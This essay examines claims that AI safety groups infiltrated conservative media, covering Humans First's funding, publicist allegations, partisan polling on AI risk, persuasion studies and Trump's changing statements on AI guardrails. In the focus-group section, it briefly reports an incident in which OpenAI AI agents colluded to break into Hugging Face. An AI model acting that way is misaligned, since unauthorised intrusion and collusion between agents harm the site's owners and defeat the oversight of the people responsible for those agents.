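Kremer's denial may be literally true without ruling out a connection. Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, and the center later lent money to Humans First. Nobody has traced specific Open Philanthropy money to Humans First. Kremer's claim about independence is harder to accept. Steinhauser recommended her at about the time the center's staff were setting the group up, and in the summer the group still owed the center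 money, though she would not say how much. Her ignorance of effective altruism is believable, but it only rebuts the suggestion that she knowingly acted as a front.

The Future of Life Institute held a secret meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to a press report reposted by the Institute for Family Studies. But two months later the organisers published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with names attached. It displays Bannon's signature next to that of Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, whom the organisers would have left out if they were trying to pass off a liberal programme as a conservative one.

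The critics' most quotable material comes from Geoffrey Miller, who wrote posts to effective altruists about fitting his talk to conservatives. A suspicious reader could take those posts as a confession of infiltration. But Miller replied that he already belonged on the right, whereas an infiltrator would only pretend to. His vagueness about religion misled listeners about him, but it doesn't show that anyone sent him.

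### Did anyone pay the guests?

There is no evidence that an AI safety group paid a nationalist show to interview a guest, or paid a guest to appear on one. The known payments went to video makers and science presenters on other platforms. Guests such as Nate Soares draw salaries from organisations that depend on donors, but their employers are publicly known.

The closest thing to an allegation came in September 2026 from Pirate Wires, a news site whose founder, Mike Solana, has been an executive at Peter Thiel's investment firm. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that the public relations firm DEY. had booked Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation. One source also said that the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

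If the sources are right, Coxon misled people, and part of what looked like a spontaneous burst of concern was planned. Still, a publicist's job is to persuade producers to invite a client, which is different from buying airtime. The allegation also concerns interviews a year after Soares was on *War Room*, and it doesn't name any nationalist programme.

People on the other side of the argument have raised the same suspicion about the accelerationists. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers, including the activist Laura Loomer, posted strikingly similar attacks on a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, thought the similarities hinted at a coordinated effort. They don't prove one, since people also copy one another without being paid.

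### Were conservatives misled about their own interests?

Surveys don't support the charge of infiltration, which implies that conservatives would not worry about AI if outsiders had not talked them into it. In a 2025 Pew poll cited by Transformer, taken before Humans First existed, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

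Many Republicans also had reasons unrelated to theories about superintelligence. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* how she had reacted in the summer of 2025 to the proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. The block would have undone child-protection legislation that Texas had just passed. In Wolcott, Indiana, the farmers Bart and Amy Snyder learned that a company planned to build a data centre 300 yards from their home. According to the Miami Herald, they feared for the local water supply and started a campaign to unseat three county officials, though they had never been active in politics.

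Schachtel concedes that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's doubts about AI may well be genuine, and writes that the coalition's organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." But political campaigns exist to harvest views that people already hold. If conservatives already held these views, the donors supplied only an organisation and some money.

At the New Jersey protest, the people who knew little about Humans First were mostly not conservatives. Renee Spaziani, a local organiser who describes herself as neither left nor right, told Transformer she had learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped to organise the 6 January rally. Some progressives had written to her beforehand, worried that Humans First was too close to the right. The protesters the reporter interviewed knew little about the group beyond its name. They had come to stop a data centre, and Humans First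 was a convenient group to protest with.

The staff who set up Humans First work for an organisation whose main concern is catastrophe, while many of the group's supporters want quieter neighbourhoods, safer children or secure jobs. Moving a data centre to another county would satisfy its neighbours but do almost nothing for people worried about extinction. The organisers didn't deceive supporters by denying that catastrophe was a concern. At the Manhattan meeting, organisers said openly that AI might outgrow human intelligence and kill everyone. Allen has said publicly that he finds such warnings exaggerated.

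Humans First has also gained little influence in the movement it is accused of infiltrating. In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Barron described its members as loyal to Trump "from the very beginning" and was confident that Trump would come to share his base's view. A source familiar with the administration replied that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. That source had a reason to belittle the group, but the administration also spent September attacking AI safety, which suggests the group had little sway over it.

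### What each side has at stake

Sacks is a venture capitalist and an adviser to Trump. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments, and Sacks denied using his position to benefit them. His firm, Craft Ventures, did not immediately answer Roytburg's request for comment on the propaganda claim.

Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump group that said it would spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda. The group, which Sacks publicly endorsed, doesn't have to name its donors and keeps them secret, though Schachtel accuses Humans First of hiding its backers. The Washington Examiner introduced him only as the publisher of The Dossier, and it isn't clear whether he was already advising the group when he wrote his articles.

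Innovation Council Action may be less formidable than it sounds. Almost three months after the group's launch, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending and found a YouTube video with 15 views. The group is headed by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* describes him much as reporters usually describe Kremer, so each side has recruited someone connected to January 6.

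Leading the Future has spent far more, putting more than $22 million into the midterm elections by early summer 2026. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported when the group launched that its positions would mostly match those of Sacks.

After the September attacks, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 X posts for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen's firm, Leading the Future or Innovation Council Action, and concluded that the accusation of a coordinated campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

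That is probably fair, but the method has limits. Johnston searched for particular words and studied the accounts that used them most, which will always turn up the professionals. A big news story also makes many people post at once without coordination, and some of the busiest critics had no known links to the industry. Johnston takes a side in the debate too, as head of the Midas Project, which campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, but concedes that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism.

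Public First Action, a nonprofit on the safety side that supports AI regulation, had spent more than $13 million on the midterms when Leading the Future had spent $22 million. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), $20 million of its money came from Anthropic. It works through separate funds for Republican and Democratic candidates. An AI company is therefore paying to elect Republicans who favour AI rules. This fits the critics' suspicions better than anything known about the podcast guests.

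Transformer is the source for most of the history of Humans First. It disclosed its funding in the article and reported facts that embarrass the group, including the unpaid loan, but it gets most of that funding from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also supported the group's incubator, the Center for AI Safety. Moskovitz, whose money funds the foundation, has invested in Anthropic.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the real grifters were the people who wrote "the grifter stories", and that many people had taken money from AI companies and were afraid to speak out. She named no one, so her accusation is as hard to check as the ones against her. Humans First could answer most of its critics by publishing the terms of the loan and a list of its donors, and Innovation Council Action could do the same.

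## Did the appearances change opinion or policy?

The interviews could have changed what listeners believe, what hosts demand or what officials do, and any one of these could change without the others. Bannon could adopt a guest's proposal without persuading his viewers, and Trump could change course for reasons unrelated to either. People who call the outreach an infiltration tend to assume that it worked, as David Sacks did when he credited "propaganda money" with turning Americans against AI.

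### Republicans were already worried

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults between 9 and 15 June 2025, just before Tristan Harris's interview with Glenn Beck and three months before Soares and Miller went on *War Room*. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. About half of each party, including independents who lean towards it, said they were more concerned than excited.

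Republican concern had been falling until then. It was 9 points higher in 2023. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) noted that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in 2021 and 2023. Joe Allen was warning *War Room*'s viewers about AI for most of that time. He may have slowed the fall among those viewers, but concern still fell across the party.

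Most of the change in the general public's concern about AI also came before these appearances. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent again in June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults.

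This question measures general concern about AI, which could be about something like cheating at school. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll that asked about extinction directly. Of 3,008 registered voters interviewed around the start of June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. That fits the Seismic Foundation's finding, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that extinction ranks lowest among the public's worries about AI. Many people say they think the guests' prediction is likely to come true but don't treat it as urgent.

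### What kind of rules do voters want?

The most detailed figures on policy come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents chose between two approaches. One would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models to stop people using AI to make bioweapons and AI evading human control. The other would impose no regulation and hold users responsible for any illegal activity. The safeguards were chosen by 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans. The survey included only about 340 Republicans, so the five-point difference between the parties could easily be chance.

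These numbers support what Bannon has asked for more than what Soares has asked for. Voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 percent to 21. They chose the ban, by 63 percent to 17, only when the alternative was no regulation. But 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to the demand in Max Tegmark's petition, and the parties barely differed. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody offers them an alternative, so the choice between standards and a ban is probably the better guide to what voters want.

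Republican support for a treaty is harder to win. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. If the guests were trying to persuade the right to support a global halt, the poll showed little sign that they had succeeded.

### Did the party gap grow in September 2026?

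In September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a hoax and his allies began their campaign against effective altruism, which gave Republicans a new reason to see AI safety as the other side's issue. Several polls from before Trump's remark, and three from the two weeks after it, break their results down by party. Among the earlier polls, YouGov asked in March about AI and the end of the human race, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked in July about AI's risks to society. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of likely voters, began the day after Trump's remark. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) followed the next week, and then a survey by the AP-NORC polling centre. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC survey.

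| Date | Source and sample | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 June 2025 | Pew Research Center, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | More concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth | 61% | 52% | 9 |
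| 10–11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute, same survey | Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| July 2026 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| 15–16 September 2026 | *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters | Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
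| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly in the US | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The two largest gaps come from the two latest polls, so the parties probably moved apart. The size of the change is uncertain because no pollster in the table asked the same question before and after Trump's remarks. Asking whether risks are "very serious" identifies only the most alarmed people, whereas the Wisconsin survey counted anyone who saw some risk. People's views of Trump may also have partly shaped their answers about whether AI is moving too fast, since he had just spent two weeks defending its speed.

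Some of the split predates September. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Democrats and Republicans had held roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats had since turned against them while Republicans had grown more favourable. Bannon attacked the companies most fiercely during those two years. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) had already studied how early American AI policy, which had looked bipartisan, became partisan in *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

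The parties are still much closer on what the government should do. Even in late September, a majority of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll that suggests the parties differ over competition with other countries. Respondents were divided over whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

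The public has not settled on which party to trust with AI either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave the Democrats a lead of 42 percent to 29 on the issue. But in the AP-NORC survey the two parties were almost level, at 23 percent to 21, and 39 percent said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An ideal experiment would play the same argument about extinction risk to Republicans and Democrats and vary only the speaker. Nobody seems to have published one, but several studies from 2026 test parts of the question.

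The most relevant evidence is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which reports on focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. In late July, participants heard a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a July incident in which AI agents from OpenAI worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.

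Engagious describes the effect as sizable but gives no numbers, and more than the executives' names changed between the two rounds. The result still matters for guests such as Geoffrey Miller, who told the National Conservatism conference that the heads of the big AI companies had warned of extinction. That argument failed with conservatives in July. A concrete event seems to have worked better than an appeal to authority. The groups also supported six specific measures, such as a kill switch and federal testing, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign could win those laws without persuading anyone about extinction.

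Some conservative men worried that U.S. regulation would leave China unconstrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Republicans may therefore be less resistant to acting with other countries when the agreement clearly constrains China.

Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports their responses to quotations about AI shown without the speakers' names. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's request that AI's builders cultivate "moral discernment". Forty-four percent agreed with Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32 percent with Marc Andreessen that developing it is a moral obligation. Miller had used versions of the first two themes at NatCon. However, a survey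 that hides the speakers can't measure the influence a trusted host might have, and none of the quotations was about extinction.

In an experiment within the same survey, each respondent considered one candidate for Congress, whose party and position on AI were randomly assigned. Trump voters became more favourable to Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters reacted the same way to Democrats. Toscano and Stone advise caution about people's predictions of how they would vote.

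Only one study has directly measured the effect of the argument in Soares and Yudkowsky's book, and its audience was very different from Bannon's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion about the book at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and a fifth lowered it.

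This suggests that the argument can shift the views of newcomers who spend a whole evening on it. But the audience had chosen to come, and half already put the risk at 50 percent or more. There was no comparison group, and the views people reported at the end of the talk may not have lasted until the next week. *War Room* viewers, by contrast, hear a shorter version between segments on other subjects.

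*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a chatbot. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the respondent's own party made it 28 percent less persuasive. If the same holds for people, an AI safety researcher whom viewers take for a Bay Area liberal would be less persuasive too, and Bannon's welcome might reduce that disadvantage. But Bolet and Foos found that naming Sky News or a YouTube channel as the source of an interview made no measurable difference, so it is still unclear whether a friendly venue helps.

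### What Bannon asked for

Bannon's demands are better documented than his viewers' beliefs, because he signs letters and gives speeches. He signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. In May 2026, he and about 60 others, including around three dozen church leaders, signed the Humans First letter to Trump. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, the signatories asked for an executive order requiring the government to test, vet and approve the most advanced models before release. They accepted that America should lead the world in AI, but said no private company should have unchecked power to release untested systems.

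People from AI safety also signed the letter. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Miller and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, Brendan Steinhauser, and Michael Toscano. The letter compared powerful AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which also need official approval. A former guest and his host were asking the president for the same thing eight months after their interview. This is the closest documented link between an appearance and a host's demand, although a shared signature doesn't show who persuaded whom.

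The letter's demand was also weaker than that of the statement Bannon had endorsed in October. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it could be built safely, whereas the letter would let companies build whatever the government approved. That may have been a sensible way to approach a president who dislikes regulation, but it is further from the halt that Soares wants.

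On 15 September 2026 Bannon spoke directly after Senator Bernie Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute organised. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Sanders wanted Congress to act, but Bannon wanted Trump to use executive power because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". He also accused the companies of leaving the public with the risks while keeping the profits.

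Sanders and Bannon disagreed most about China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. Soares and Yudkowsky had appeared on Bannon's show a year earlier, but it was Sanders, a left-wing senator, who proposed their central remedy. Bannon shared their alarm, whether or not they had prompted it, but on China he kept the position nationalists held before any of these guests appeared.

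There is less evidence about other hosts. Megyn Kelly adopted one of Harris's proposals during their interview, when she agreed that voters should reject candidates funded by Leading the Future, but that doesn't show that she kept repeating it. Beck had already signed the superintelligence statement when Tegmark came to promote it.

### Trump from "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's statements on AI changed several times in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it. On 13 September, Ingham (2026) reported in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* that Trump had played down the risks and rejected a slowdown, but said guardrails could be added.

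A day later Trump was much more hostile. He dismissed the fears as a hoax and, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI himself. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quoted him as saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". Bannon made his appeal for executive action the next afternoon.

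By 20 September, Trump had begun talking about an "AI Force" while still describing the backlash as a Democratic hoax (Stan, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, 2026). On 29 September, he announced an accord with the heads of AI companies that would include internal and external reviews of the technology (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 4 October, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

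In November Trump told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails on AI and would work with Democrats on them, as long as the United States did not fall far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) presented this openness as new, though he had said something similar the day before he called the fears about AI a hoax. Ten days after that report, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

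The tone had softened since mid-September, but the substance had changed less. The Humans First letter asked for mandatory government approval, whereas an accord under which companies police themselves is closer to the voluntary approach that likely voters had rejected by 65 percent to 22 in the AI Policy Institute's survey. A task force could lead to binding rules or be a way to postpone them. Congress offered little more in September. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said lawmakers would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but ruled out a moratorium.

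### Could the interviews have caused any of this?

The interviews probably did little to make Bannon hostile to AI. He hired Allen in 2021 and was comparing the heads of AI companies to the horsemen of the apocalypse by June 2025, before any safety researcher is known to have been on the show. Hosts also tend to invite people they already agree with, so a host's demands would resemble a guest's views even if the interview had changed nothing.

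The public had much more prominent reasons for alarm than these appearances. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in September reached far more people than *War Room* does. Many voters also had personal reasons for concern, such as a data centre near their house or a child attached to a chatbot.

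National polls could also miss a real effect. If one Republican in 20 regularly watched *War Room*, and the interviews made a tenth of those viewers newly worried about extinction, the figure for all Republicans would rise by only half a percentage point. The AP-NORC survey has a margin of error of 2.9 points for the whole sample and a larger one for Republicans alone. The flat trend in concern and the high Republican support for guardrails are both weak evidence about whether the interviews changed opinion.

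Trump had more obvious reasons to soften than anything said on Bannon's show. The heads of the largest AI companies had asked for a slowdown, and midterm elections were due on 3 November. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. In early October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration was taking the risks too lightly.

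The best case for the guests' influence is indirect. By working with Bannon, they helped produce a public demand for AI rules from Trump's own supporters, which made it harder to dismiss the subject as a Democratic invention. Daniel Schiff, one of the political scientists who studied how AI became partisan, told WCBM in May that it was "another question" whether the letter would change anything by itself. He thought the coalition behind it mattered more, since it could fund candidates, talk to church groups and work in the states. But the coalition also grew out of conferences, petitions and private meetings, and its members might have found one another without the broadcasts.

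No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the interviews, but an experiment on audiences would be fairly easy to run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which people answer questions about AI, read a packet and then answer again. One packet contains "Doomsday" articles about severe risks. Researchers could replace the packets with recordings and randomly assign Republicans to watch Soares on *War Room*, Soares on CNN in the same week, or an unrelated segment. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a five-point difference, and should question them again a month later. Comparing the *War Room* and CNN groups would show whether Bannon's welcome adds to the effect of the argument itself.

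A panel survey could study real viewers instead. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed 1,241 of the 1,330 people from its winter survey, so keeping a panel together is feasible. A panel survey of viewers would have to ask which shows people watch, and include enough *War Room* viewers to compare them with similar Republicans who don't watch, both before and after a major interview.

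Researchers could use the thousands of *War Room* transcripts to count how often Bannon talked about loss of control, testing or a treaty before and after September 2025. A sudden change after the interviews, with no similar change on comparable shows that had no such guests, would be good evidence that the interviews influenced him. To show influence on officials, researchers would need documents or testimony from inside the White House, such as a draft order that borrowed the letter's wording or an aide's account of Trump mentioning something he had seen on Bannon's show.
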